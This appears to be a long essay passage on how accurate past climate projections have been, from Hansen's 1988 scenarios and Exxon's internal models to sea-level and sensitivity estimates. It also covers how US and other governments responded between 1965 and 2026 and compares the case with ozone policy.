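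The gases explain only part of the excess. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about a fifth more than the real world for the same forcing. The difference could be due to chance, but the model was probably somewhat too sensitive. Its eventual warming for doubled carbon dioxide was 4.2°C, and RealClimate estimates that 3.6°C would have matched better. According to Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?*, the climatologist John Christy, a critic of climate models, concluded that the model was considerably more sensitive than the real atmosphere. He was right about the direction of the error, but he did not allow for the projected CFCs that were never emitted.

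Hansen's projections look much less accurate if Scenario A is taken as his forecast. RealClimate accuses another critic, Pat Michaels, of telling Congress that the predictions were wrong by 300% and showing a graph from which he had erased Scenarios B and C. *Thoughts on Hansen et al 1988*, a post on the sceptical blog Climate Audit, makes the fairer complaint that Hansen, who had called B the most plausible scenario in testimony in November 1987, did not do so in his June 1988 testimony. The published paper did single out B, but a senator who had only the June testimony would not have known which scenario Hansen expected.

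### Exxon's projections

Scientists at the oil company Exxon also made projections, many of them in internal memos. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 from public archives, one of which the company provided. They added 72 peer-reviewed papers that company scientists wrote or co-wrote. Like Hausfather and colleagues, they kept only documents that gave both future temperatures and the forcing behind them. Seven memos and five papers qualified, and these contained 16 projections. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

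Ten of the 16 projections, or 63%, were consistent with later temperatures. If each graph or table counts once, however many scenarios it contains, the figure is ten out of 12, or 83%. Supran and colleagues report that "63 to 83%" were accurate, a range that reflects the two ways of counting rather than a margin of error. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C for the academic and government models.

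| Projections | Skill on temperature | Skill on implied response |
|---|---|---|
| Academic and government, 1970–2007 (18) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All that Exxon scientists reported, 1977–2003 (16) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Exxon scientists' own models (12) | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Exxon's projections score higher on average for temperature than any of Hansen's three scenarios, but the comparison is a little unfair to Hansen, who meant A and C as extremes, whereas 12 of Exxon's 16 projections were central cases. Hansen's A and B score higher than Exxon's average on the implied response. Scenario C does badly on that measure because its forcing hardly changed after 2000, and the method does not work well when the model's forcing differs so much from the real forcing over time.

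Exxon's projections varied in accuracy. One from 1985 had a skill score of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, while the earliest, from 1977, overestimated warming so much that a forecast of no change would have been more accurate. A 1982 briefing that circulated widely among managers included a projection that scored 0.82. Company documents from 1979 to 1985 also estimated that warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that scientists had detected a human effect on the climate.

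Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check their work. But the documents are public, and they scored the projections with the same method Hausfather and colleagues applied to academic models. Exxon's managers had projections about as good as any in the world, yet for years the company told the public that the science was too uncertain. More accurate projections would hardly have changed what the company said.

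### Climate sensitivity and sea level

In 1979, the US government asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust climate models. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), the report of a study group led by Jule Charney of MIT, estimated *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, at "near 3°C with a probable error of ±1.5°C".

This estimate is harder to check than a temperature trend, because carbon dioxide has not yet doubled and the oceans would take decades to warm in response if it had. Later research has barely changed it, and the IPCC's best estimate is still 3°C. According to a 2020 reassessment quoted in CleanTechnica's *The Best Case Climate Warming Scenario Is So Not Happening* (2020), the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C had proved difficult to narrow in 40 years. The estimate seems to have been accurate but imprecise, since a doubling would cause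 three times as much warming at the high end of the range as at the low end.

Charney and colleagues also expected the oceans to delay the warming by decades. People might therefore get no clear warning until there was enough carbon dioxide in the air to make appreciable climate change inevitable. The foreword includes the warning that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". In terms of option value, this was a forecast that the most convincing evidence would arrive after some options were gone.

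Sea-level projections have also been accurate, though partly by luck. In 1996, the IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 centimeters over the following 30 years, and satellites have measured 9. But a 2025 evaluation by Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf found that the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimeters, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The IPCC's best estimate for Antarctica was a contribution of −1 centimeter to a total rise of 49 centimeters by 2100, as reproduced in a table in its 2001 *Working Group I* report. Since the 30-year projection was only about 1 centimeter too low, the IPCC must have overestimated something else.

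That error could matter more in the future, because the ice sheets' share of sea level rise is growing. The IPCC's likely range for the rise by 2100 is now 44 to 76 centimeters with medium emissions, and the IPCC cannot rule out more. Carbon Brief's *The challenges in projecting future global sea levels* (2026) explains that the outcome depends partly on the shape of the rock beneath the ice, which nobody has mapped precisely along much of the Antarctic coast.

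Regional sea-level projections have a shorter record. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues (2026) tested those the IPCC published in 2013. After filtering out most natural variation, they found that observations fell within the 90% confidence interval across 96% of the ocean's area. But coastal towns also need to know whether their land is moving. Jakarta sinks about 10 centimeters in a year, which is more than the world's oceans have risen in three decades.

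### Selection and tuning

Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, wrote in RealClimate's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that they had gathered all the models from the period that published both warming and forcing. He was replying to sceptics who object that it is easy to make old models look good by choosing the right ones. Schmidt works at the NASA institute where Hansen built his model, so it helps that the group put its data and code online for anybody to repeat the calculation. The 17 projections are not fully independent, because three are Hansen's 1988 scenarios and two more come from a single Hansen paper of 1981.

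A second objection is that modelers know past temperatures and can adjust uncertain parts of a model, such as its clouds, until it reproduces them. This does weaken tests against past temperatures. But Sawyer could not have adjusted his estimate to fit the 1990s, and the temperatures he knew would have suggested cooling.

Errors can also cancel out. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection has a skill score of 0.91 on temperature, but he assumed too little forcing and his model's climate responded too strongly to it. Several models of the time made both errors because they ignored the delay from the oceans and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. The second score is meant to detect such cases, and Mitchell's projection failed on it. But that score depends on estimates of the true forcing, which Schmidt acknowledges are uncertain, mainly because the cooling effect of airborne particles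 is hard to measure.

Roy Spencer, a longtime critic of climate models, prefers to judge them by temperatures high above the tropics, where they project the fastest warming. In *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, Spencer (2026) calls their record there an epic failure. RealClimate disputes the way he compares models with observations. Even if Spencer is right about the tropics, the projections that governments and Exxon's managers had were of average surface warming, and those came true.

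### Record heat

The years 2023 to 2026 are set to be the four hottest on record, according to World Meteorological Organization figures reported in *El Niño to push 2026 among hottest years on record* (Trapnell, 2026). Some scientists now suspect that the standard projections are too low.

Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* finds that the newest generation of models, run around 2020, warms about 25% faster than the world has since 1970. A few of these "hot models" have climate sensitivities above 5°C, and in its 2021 report the IPCC replaced the simple average of the models with its own lower projections. But the same comparison finds that the newest models fit the last two decades better than their predecessors do, and concludes that it is too early to say whether the recent acceleration will last. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) describes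 a study that found that the hot models are the accurate ones. By its figures, existing policies lead to 3.25°C of warming instead of 2.6°C.

Hansen has treated the heat as a test of his view that climate sensitivity is higher than most scientists think. In April 2026, when the year was running cooler than 2024, he forecast that it would end as the hottest on record. Hansen (2026) derives the forecast from that view in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*. In early November the outcome was still open. Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, gave 2026 a 67% chance of passing 2024 on the average of six datasets. The EU's Copernicus service gave it a 20% chance of tying or passing 2024, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *2026 'most likely' to be second-hottest year on record* (2026).

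A record temperature in 2026 would be weak evidence for Hansen's view, because the year also has an exceptionally strong El Niño, a natural pattern in which the Pacific releases stored heat. Models with ordinary climate sensitivity also produce record years when an El Niño adds to a warming trend. When 2023 broke the record, RealClimate found that the year was in line with the models' long-term projections in almost every comparison.

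### What forecasters got wrong

The early modelers predicted temperatures much better than emissions, which they usually overestimated. Most of the projections that Hausfather and colleagues collected put future carbon dioxide too high, some by as much as 40 ppm. The geochemist Wally Broecker expected 424 ppm in 2016 and the IPCC's 1990 report expected 418, but the actual level was 404. Charney and colleagues said they were not competent to forecast human society, but they calculated when carbon dioxide would double under different rates of growth in fossil fuel use. It would double by about 2030 if use kept growing by 4% a year, 15 to 20 years later if growth fell to 2%, and well into the twenty-second century if use stayed constant.

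*Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) could not predict where the damage would fall. It projected that regional changes would differ from one another by at least as much as the global average changed, and stated that nobody could yet predict these regional changes with confidence. A farmer or a mayor in 1979 could have learned that the world would probably warm by several degrees, but not whether the local river would flood or run dry, so the global projection was little help with local decisions.

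Forecasts of the cost of clean energy were badly wrong. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compiles 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a drop of about 80%, compared with the 23% or so implied by the average projection.

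Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050*, found that wind power costs, too, had fallen far faster since 2015 than experts predicted that year. Projections of installations were no more accurate. For years, the main scenarios of the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, showed annual solar installations roughly leveling off while the real number kept climbing. The agency points out that its scenarios are projections based on existing policies, which is a fair defense of its methods, but many readers took them as forecasts.

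So scientists forecast the warming well, but economists and energy analysts made poor forecasts of the cost of avoiding it. The cost-loss rule requires both estimates. Suppose the expected damage from a corroded tank is $32,000, and the plating company wrongly believes that relining it costs $40,000 instead of $10,000. The company will leave the tank alone, even if the engineer's estimate of the risk is perfectly calibrated. To correct the mistake, the company needs a quotation from a new supplier rather than another year of studying corrosion.

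The cost of solar power is harder to forecast than the price of a tank because it depends on how people respond to the forecast. Panels became cheap partly because manufacturers learned from making so many of them. If governments and utilities expect solar power to stay expensive and buy little of it, manufacturers will learn more slowly, which will help keep it expensive.

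## What governments did with the climate projections, 1965 to 2026

In November 1965, President Lyndon Johnson received a report from his science advisers, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*. In an appendix, the oceanographer Roger Revelle and four colleagues projected that the air would hold about 25% more carbon dioxide by 2000, perhaps enough to change the climate markedly. The actual increase was about 15%. Johnson was receptive, having told Congress nine months earlier that burning fossil fuels was steadily adding carbon dioxide to the air. But the only remedy Revelle's group discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans, which they thought might cost $500 million a year. They did not suggest burning less fossil fuel, so Johnson had no practical measure to adopt.

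### Advice to wait

In 1980, Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences for a fuller study. A committee chaired by the physicist William Nierenberg wrote it, and it appeared in 1983 as *Changing Climate*. The committee kept Charney's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity. It expected carbon dioxide to reach 600 ppm, roughly double its preindustrial level, in the third quarter of the twenty-first century, with a 1-in-20 chance of a doubling before 2035. It recommended more research rather than an immediate move away from fossil fuels, and saw reason for "caution, not panic".

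Historians disagree about how the committee arrived at this advice. Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that Nierenberg had used the economists' chapters to play down alarming science. Nicolas Nierenberg, the chairman's son, and two co-authors replied in 2010 that the members had broadly agreed with one another and with scientific opinion at the time. On either account, the committee based its advice to wait on judgments about how easily people could adapt, how much it would cost to give up coal, and how much scientists would soon learn, rather than on a milder projection of warming.

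The hope of learning soon was partly disappointed. Scientists learned a great deal in the 30 years to 2013, including that the warming had begun, but the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity that year was no narrower than the range 30 years earlier. A government that had waited for a narrower estimate of the eventual warming would still have been waiting in 2013, by which time carbon dioxide had risen from 343 to 397 ppm.

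Cutting emissions also looked hopeless in 1983. In *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, published the same season, Stephen Seidel and Dale Keyes of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated that even a ban on coal in 2000 would delay a warming of 2°C by only about 15 years, from 2040 to 2055. An official who believed both reports could reasonably conclude that the problem was real and that little could be done about it.

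Politicians began to discuss emissions targets in 1988. Four days after Hansen's Senate testimony that June, more than 300 scientists and officials from 46 countries met in Toronto and called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The target was not binding, and global emissions from fossil fuels rose by about a third between 1988 and 2005.

### From Rio to Paris

Governments promised in the 1992 UN climate convention to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Industrialized countries also set a goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, which the United States had insisted should not be binding. The US Senate approved the convention by 92 votes to 0, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the US withdrawal from it. US emissions in 2000 were more than a tenth higher than in 1990.

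In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto negotiations on binding emissions limits, the US Senate resolved by 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that would seriously harm its economy, or that limited its emissions without setting limits for developing countries over the same period. The resolution contained no objection to the science. One sponsor, Robert Byrd, represented West Virginia, a coal state. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate for ratification, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

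Projections of warming changed little between the Senate votes of 1992 and 1997, but the science became firmer. In 1995 the IPCC announced that it could detect a human influence on the climate. The senators had voted for an aim in 1992, whereas the limits they considered in 1997 would cost their states money.

The countries that did accept limits under Kyoto mostly kept to them. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 full participants complied, nine of them with the help of credits bought from others. Some of this compliance took little effort, because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed before the protocol existed, which cut emissions there far below the limits. Emissions in China and other countries without limits grew quickly.

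Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and reports on its progress, but nobody can force a country to meet its target. President Barack Obama therefore held that the agreement did not need the Senate's approval. The United States joined without a vote, which also made it easy to leave.

### The United States in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump first took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, and Joe Biden rejoined in 2021. Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July, Congress cut back the clean-energy subsidies it had passed in 2022. On January 7, 2026, Trump directed the government to leave the 1992 climate convention and the IPCC as well. No other country has announced plans to leave the convention. The exit from Paris took effect on January 27, and the exit from the convention is due in 2027, according to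 EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

The most important change in US policy came on February 12, 2026, when the EPA repealed its 2009 *endangerment finding*. *Trump's EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change* (Daly, 2026) describes the finding as the legal basis for nearly all climate rules under the Clean Air Act. The act requires the agency to set standards for vehicle emissions if it judges that they cause or contribute to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases counted as pollution under the act and that the agency could not refuse to regulate them just because it preferred other policies. The agency made the finding two years later, relying heavily on IPCC and US government assessments, and then set standards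 for cars.

This is one of the clearest cases of climate projections leading to a precaution. Congress had already required an agency to act on a certain kind of forecast, so no new vote was needed. Action still depended on officials and judges who accepted that reading of the law.

EPA's *President Trump and Administrator Zeldin Deliver Single Largest Deregulatory Action in U.S* (2026) gives the agency's reasons for the repeal. The main one was its legal conclusion that Congress had never given it authority to regulate vehicles to limit global climate change. The agency also said that many of the predictions behind the finding "did not materialize", but it named none in the announcement, and the record of surface warming gives the claim little support. Finally, the agency calculated that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would have no material effect on the global climate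 by 2100.

That calculation is also a climate projection, but it considers one share of emissions in isolation. American road vehicles emit about 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that 200 billion tonnes add about 0.1°C to peak warming, so 75 years of American driving would add roughly 0.06°C. World emissions of carbon dioxide are about 40 billion tonnes a year, or some 27 shares of that size. If each share is judged immaterial on its own, no government has reason to cut any of them.

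Several states, including Massachusetts and California, challenged the repeal in March. Their case was still pending on November 19, 2026, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

### Emissions and projected warming

UNEP's latest review appeared in October 2026, and Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints its summary. Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes, 0.1 billion less than in 2024, but the margin of error is 5.5 billion, so nobody knows whether emissions have peaked. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose, but a fall in emissions from land use, partly due to fewer wildfires, offset the increase.

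Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. Global emissions growth has still slowed since 2016, from 1.7% a year to 0.8%. If the earlier rate had continued, the world would have emitted about 5 billion tonnes more in 2025.

Under current policies, UNEP projects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. If countries kept all the promises in their latest plans, warming would be 2.6°C, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate* (2026). The 2.6°C figure is higher than last year's, partly because the United States has left the Paris Agreement. Anne Olhoff, a lead author of the review, expects the change in US policy to add about 0.1°C by 2100.

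UNEP also no longer considers it possible to limit warming to 1.5°C with "no or limited overshoot", which means exceeding the limit by less than 0.1°C. In its best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035, while the new national plans would cut them by 11 to 15%. The scenario also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, equal to eight years of current emissions.

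The gap between governments' plans and the most ambitious pathway is 16 billion tonnes in 2035. It would have been 25 billion under last year's pathway, which assumed cuts from 2020. Rogelj (2026), who helped write the review, warns that the smaller gap is not a sign of progress. The gap shrank because UNEP replaced the old pathway, which delay had made impossible, with a worse one that is easier to approach.

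### What climate laws have achieved

The warnings had some effect. In *Reduction in Greenhouse Gas Emissions from National Climate Legislation*, Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser (2020) used data on 133 countries from 1999 to 2016 to test whether countries emitted less carbon dioxide per dollar of economic output after passing more climate laws. They allowed for lasting differences between countries and for trends that all countries shared. Each new law was associated with a reduction of 0.78% in its first three years and 1.79% after that. At that rate, a country with ten laws more than three years old would emit about 16% less per dollar of output than it would have without them.

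Across countries, the estimated savings totalled 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016 and 38 billion tonnes over the whole period, or about one year of global carbon dioxide emissions. The estimate depends on some generous assumptions, such as giving a law that creates a committee the same weight as one that closes coal plants. Governments may also find it easiest to pass climate laws when emissions are about to fall anyway, which would make the laws look more effective than they are.

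In *Climate Policies That Achieved Major Emission Reductions*, Annika Stechemesser, Nicolas Koch and colleagues (2024) first used a statistical method to search for sudden, lasting drops in emissions from buildings, electricity, industry or transport that similar countries did not share. They then checked a database of 1,500 policies in 41 countries from 1998 to 2022 to see which ones a government had introduced around the time of each drop. They found 63 large drops, averaging 19% and totalling 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes. Most followed a mix of policies. In its electricity sector, for example, Britain combined a minimum carbon price with subsidies for renewable power and the closure of coal plants.

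More than 63 of the 1,500 policies probably worked, because several policies often contributed to one drop and the method cannot detect a measure that lowers emissions slowly over 20 years. Eskander and Fankhauser's method can detect slow effects, but may also include changes that laws did not cause. The true effect probably lies between the two studies' estimates. The IPCC's 2022 assessment gives a similar range for the emissions avoided each year, from at least 1.8 billion tonnes, the sum of separate estimates for individual policies, to Eskander and Fankhauser's 5.9 billion. That is about 3 to 10% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at the time.

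Projected warming has also come down. NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* reports that the Climate Action Tracker, a project that rates national climate policies, projected about 3.6°C of warming by 2100 under the policies of 2015 and now projects 2.6°C, with nearly all of the improvement coming before the last four years. UNEP now projects 2.8°C, but sources differ on its starting point. Carbon Brief reports that the agency projected just below 4°C under the policies of 2015, while UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives a starting point of 3 to 3.5°C. The improvement could therefore be more than 1°C or as little as 0.2°C.

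### Cheap technology and who paid for it

NewClimate Institute credits the Paris Agreement with reforms that "would likely not have happened otherwise". But emissions projections also fell because solar and wind power became cheap faster than expected, and people now buy solar panels even in countries with hardly any climate policy. Part of the fall only corrected an error in the earlier projections. Analysts in 2015 assumed that solar power would stay expensive. If they had forecast its cost correctly, they would have projected less warming from the same policies, and the projections would have fallen less since then.

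Policy and cheap technology are hard to separate because governments paid for much of the learning that made the technology cheap. The price of solar panels fell by about 97% from 1980 to 2012. *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik, 2018) attributes roughly 60% of that fall to things that a growing market encourages, such as larger factories and company research. For most of that period, the market existed because of subsidies.

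It is less clear whether climate projections prompted the subsidies. In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), Gregory Nemet describes how several countries developed the industry in turn. The United States and Japan funded solar research after the 1973 oil shock, when they were worried about imported fuel. Germany then created a large market by guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity, and Chinese manufacturers built factories to supply it.

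Germany is the best case for the influence of forecasts. A West German parliamentary commission began studying the threat to the atmosphere in 1987 and recommended deep cuts in carbon dioxide emissions, and the purpose clause of the 2000 renewable energy law refers to protecting the climate. But many supporters of the law had wanted an alternative to nuclear power since the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and others wanted jobs. China invested in solar power for industrial reasons and, later, because of dirty air in its cities. Without climate projections, solar power would probably have become cheap later than it did, though nobody can say when.

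None of these supporters needed a more accurate projection. The German commission reported while climate sensitivity was still uncertain by a factor of three.

### Did narrower projections bring policy?

The IPCC's successive estimates of climate sensitivity allow a rough test of whether governments were waiting for more precision. If they were, we would expect them to have acted when scientists narrowed the range.

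| Assessment | Climate sensitivity (°C) | Human influence on warming | Policies in the following years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 | Not yet detected | None aimed at emissions |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5 | Not yet detected | Swedish and Norwegian carbon taxes, 1991; UN convention, 1992 |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5–4.5 | "Discernible" | Senate vote and Kyoto Protocol, 1997 |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5 | Likely the main cause | US rejection of Kyoto, 2001; EU carbon market, 2005 |
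| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 | Very likely the main cause | UK Climate Change Act, 2008; US endangerment finding, 2009 |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | Extremely likely the main cause | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4 | Unequivocal | US clean-energy subsidies, 2022; US repeals, 2025–26 |

The range narrowed slightly in 2007 but widened again in 2013, so it was as wide before governments reached the Paris Agreement in 2015 as it had been in 1979. According to researchers at the London School of Economics, the number of climate laws worldwide grew from about 60 in 1997 to more than 1,200 in 2017, a period with no lasting improvement in precision. The range halved in 2021. The United States passed its largest climate law the following year and then dismantled much of it, while the Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming barely changed.

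The test shows no sign that governments were waiting for a narrower range. However, seven assessments cannot prove much, and their ranges are not quite comparable, because the IPCC attached a probability of about two in three to its range only from 2001. The cost-loss rule may explain the result. Even 1.5°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide would have justified some precaution, so narrowing the range could change how much a careful government did but would hardly affect whether it acted.

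Other qualities of the forecasts fit the timing of government action better. Confidence that people were causing the warming rose with every assessment after 1990, which mattered directly when the EPA needed a finding that would survive in court. Specificity may have mattered too. In October 2018, the IPCC concluded in a special report that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. Within days, the British government asked its climate advisers whether to tighten the national target, and in June 2019 Parliament replaced an 80% cut by 2050 with net zero. Net-zero targets soon covered most of the world's emissions.

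The 2050 date was easier to write into law than a range of temperatures. The special report probably influenced the form and timing of the British target, but large climate protests also began in the same months, clean power had become cheap, and ministers risked little by announcing a target for 2050. The report's effect on emissions is much harder to establish.

### Why governments did not do more

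*Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (2021), by Isak Stoddard, Kevin Anderson and colleagues, reviews why carbon dioxide emissions had risen 60% since 1990. It covers nine areas, including the fossil fuel industry, international negotiations, economic inequality and the habits of the rich, and finds that powerful groups protected their interests in all of them. Stoddard and colleagues also criticize the models governments use to plan emissions cuts. Many of these models rely on the assumption that people will later remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, which makes delaying cuts look acceptable.

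Power is such a broad explanation that it would fit almost any record of delay. It helps to ask which governments would have acted, and when, if each narrower explanation were true.

Free-riding was a plausible obstacle from the beginning, since every country gains from other countries' emissions cuts. The Senate's complaint about China in 1997 and the EPA's calculation about vehicles in 2026 are both free-rider arguments. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger object that governments have often acted without waiting for others. Sweden taxed carbon in 1991, and other countries went ahead with Kyoto after the United States rejected it. The events of 2025 seem to support their objection. Carbon Brief reports that UNEP raised its projection of US emissions in 2030 by a billion tonnes because of the policy reversals, but that lower projections for China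 and several other countries more than offset the increase.

Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that such evidence does not rule out free-riding. In the three-country treaty example, each country does some cleanup even without a treaty. A free-riding country can therefore act alone, and keep acting after others quit, while still doing too little. Free-riding explains why national efforts fall short of what would be best for the world, but not why a country whose share of the world's emissions stays the same does much more in one year than in another.

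Domestic costs explain more of that variation. The losses from a carbon price fall on coal miners, oil companies and heavy industry, who know exactly what they stand to lose. The benefits are spread over everyone, including people not yet born. *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, 2019) examines lobbying over a US bill to cap emissions, which passed the House in 2009 but not the Senate. It uses prediction market prices and share price movements to work out which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill. It finds that lobbying by the expected losers was more effective, and estimates that lobbying overall reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. In 2022, Congress passed subsidies instead of a cap, which gave companies something to gain.

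Some of the same companies also paid to make the science look weaker than it was. Oil, coal and car companies set up the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. In a 1998 plan, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute defined success partly as getting ordinary citizens to recognize uncertainties in climate science. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared what ExxonMobil wrote for different readers. The company acknowledged that people were warming the climate in about 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers that took a position. It did so in 12% of its paid newspaper columns and expressed doubt in 81%.

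Organized doubt cannot explain why governments did nothing before 1989, when hardly anyone was paying to confuse them. It was not needed in 1997 either, because senators could vote against binding limits without questioning the science. It probably mattered most after that, by giving politicians who already opposed the costs a respectable reason to say no. Bush, for example, cited incomplete scientific knowledge in 2001. No one knows how much faster the United States would have acted without the campaigns, because researchers have no comparable case in which companies kept quiet.

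Party loyalty helps explain the recent reversal in American climate policy, but not inaction before the parties divided or in countries where they never did. The Senate's climate votes in 1992 and 1997 were unanimous, and in 2008 both major candidates for president supported a limit on emissions. The parties then moved apart. The Senate passed the 2022 subsidies 51 to 50 with no Republican votes, and cut them back in 2025 by 51 to 50 with no Democratic votes. The vice president broke the tie both times. No new projection in those three years could account for the reversal, so party control of the Senate and the White House is a much better explanation.

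Another common explanation is that people care less about harm that is decades away, but this was probably not the main obstacle, because governments did not speed up as the harm arrived. The Climate Action Tracker's projection stopped improving just as the world entered its hottest years on record, and the United States repealed its climate policies during those years. The explanation fits 1983 better, when the academy's committee was discussing a doubling of carbon dioxide some 80 years off.

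Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, argues in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that research can prolong a dispute that is really about values. Nature is complicated enough for different disciplines to produce different sound results, and each side can pick the ones that suit it. An economist who studies growth and an ecologist who studies coral reefs may both be right and still support opposite policies. More research then gives both sides more material, while politicians can postpone the argument about values by calling for further study. Sarewitz proposes settling the values first, through politics, and then using science to pursue the chosen goals.

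American history partly supports him. In 1990, while the government was resisting binding targets, Congress created a climate research program that has cost more than a billion dollars in most years since. And in 2026 the EPA used climate models to argue against regulating emissions. But if research itself fed the dispute, the same IPCC reports should have divided other countries too. In Britain, only a handful of members of Parliament voted against the Climate Change Act of 2008. When the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal it, she accepted that climate change was real but objected to the cost.

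## Other technological harms compared: ozone, acid rain, asbestos, leaded petrol and the year 2000 bug

In September 1987, governments that had set no limits on carbon dioxide agreed to halve their use of CFCs, which destroy ozone. The forecasts behind that treaty were less reliable than the climate projections of the time, and the models had recently failed to predict the largest ozone loss yet measured. Forecast accuracy is therefore a poor explanation for why governments did better on ozone than on climate. Other technological harms allow a wider comparison because they differ in who paid for precautions, who stood to suffer, whether a substitute existed, and whether something visible happened before anyone acted.

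### The ozone forecasts

CFCs were cheap, stable and neither toxic nor flammable, and companies used them mainly in spray cans. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. The gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone in a chain reaction that two Michigan scientists had described a year earlier while studying rocket exhaust. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, so this was a forecast from chemistry alone.

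Americans reacted before their government did. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. He suggests they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and spray cans are easy to give up. In 1977, Congress let the EPA regulate anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and so endanger health. Nearly the same wording later supported the agency's finding on greenhouse gases. In 1978, the EPA used another law to ban CFCs in nonessential sprays, and production of those sprays fell by almost 95%. The United States had accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use.

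The National Academy of Sciences kept revising its estimate of how much ozone would eventually disappear. Its first two figures are in *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980), and the next two are in NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*.

| Academy report | Eventual loss of ozone | US policy in the following years |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | Ozone law, 1977; aerosol ban, 1978 |
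| 1979 | 16.5% | No further limits |
| 1982 | 5–9% | Support for a worldwide aerosol ban, 1983 |
| 1984 | 2–4% | Proposal for 95% cuts, 1986; Montreal Protocol, 1987 |

The United States did close to the least about ozone after 1979, when the forecast loss was highest, and close to the most after 1984, when it was lowest. The lower forecasts reassured some officials. In 1982, members of the US delegation to the international talks said that they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known then what they knew now. But the government began pressing for international controls the next year, apparently in part because the EPA had a new head, William Ruckelshaus.

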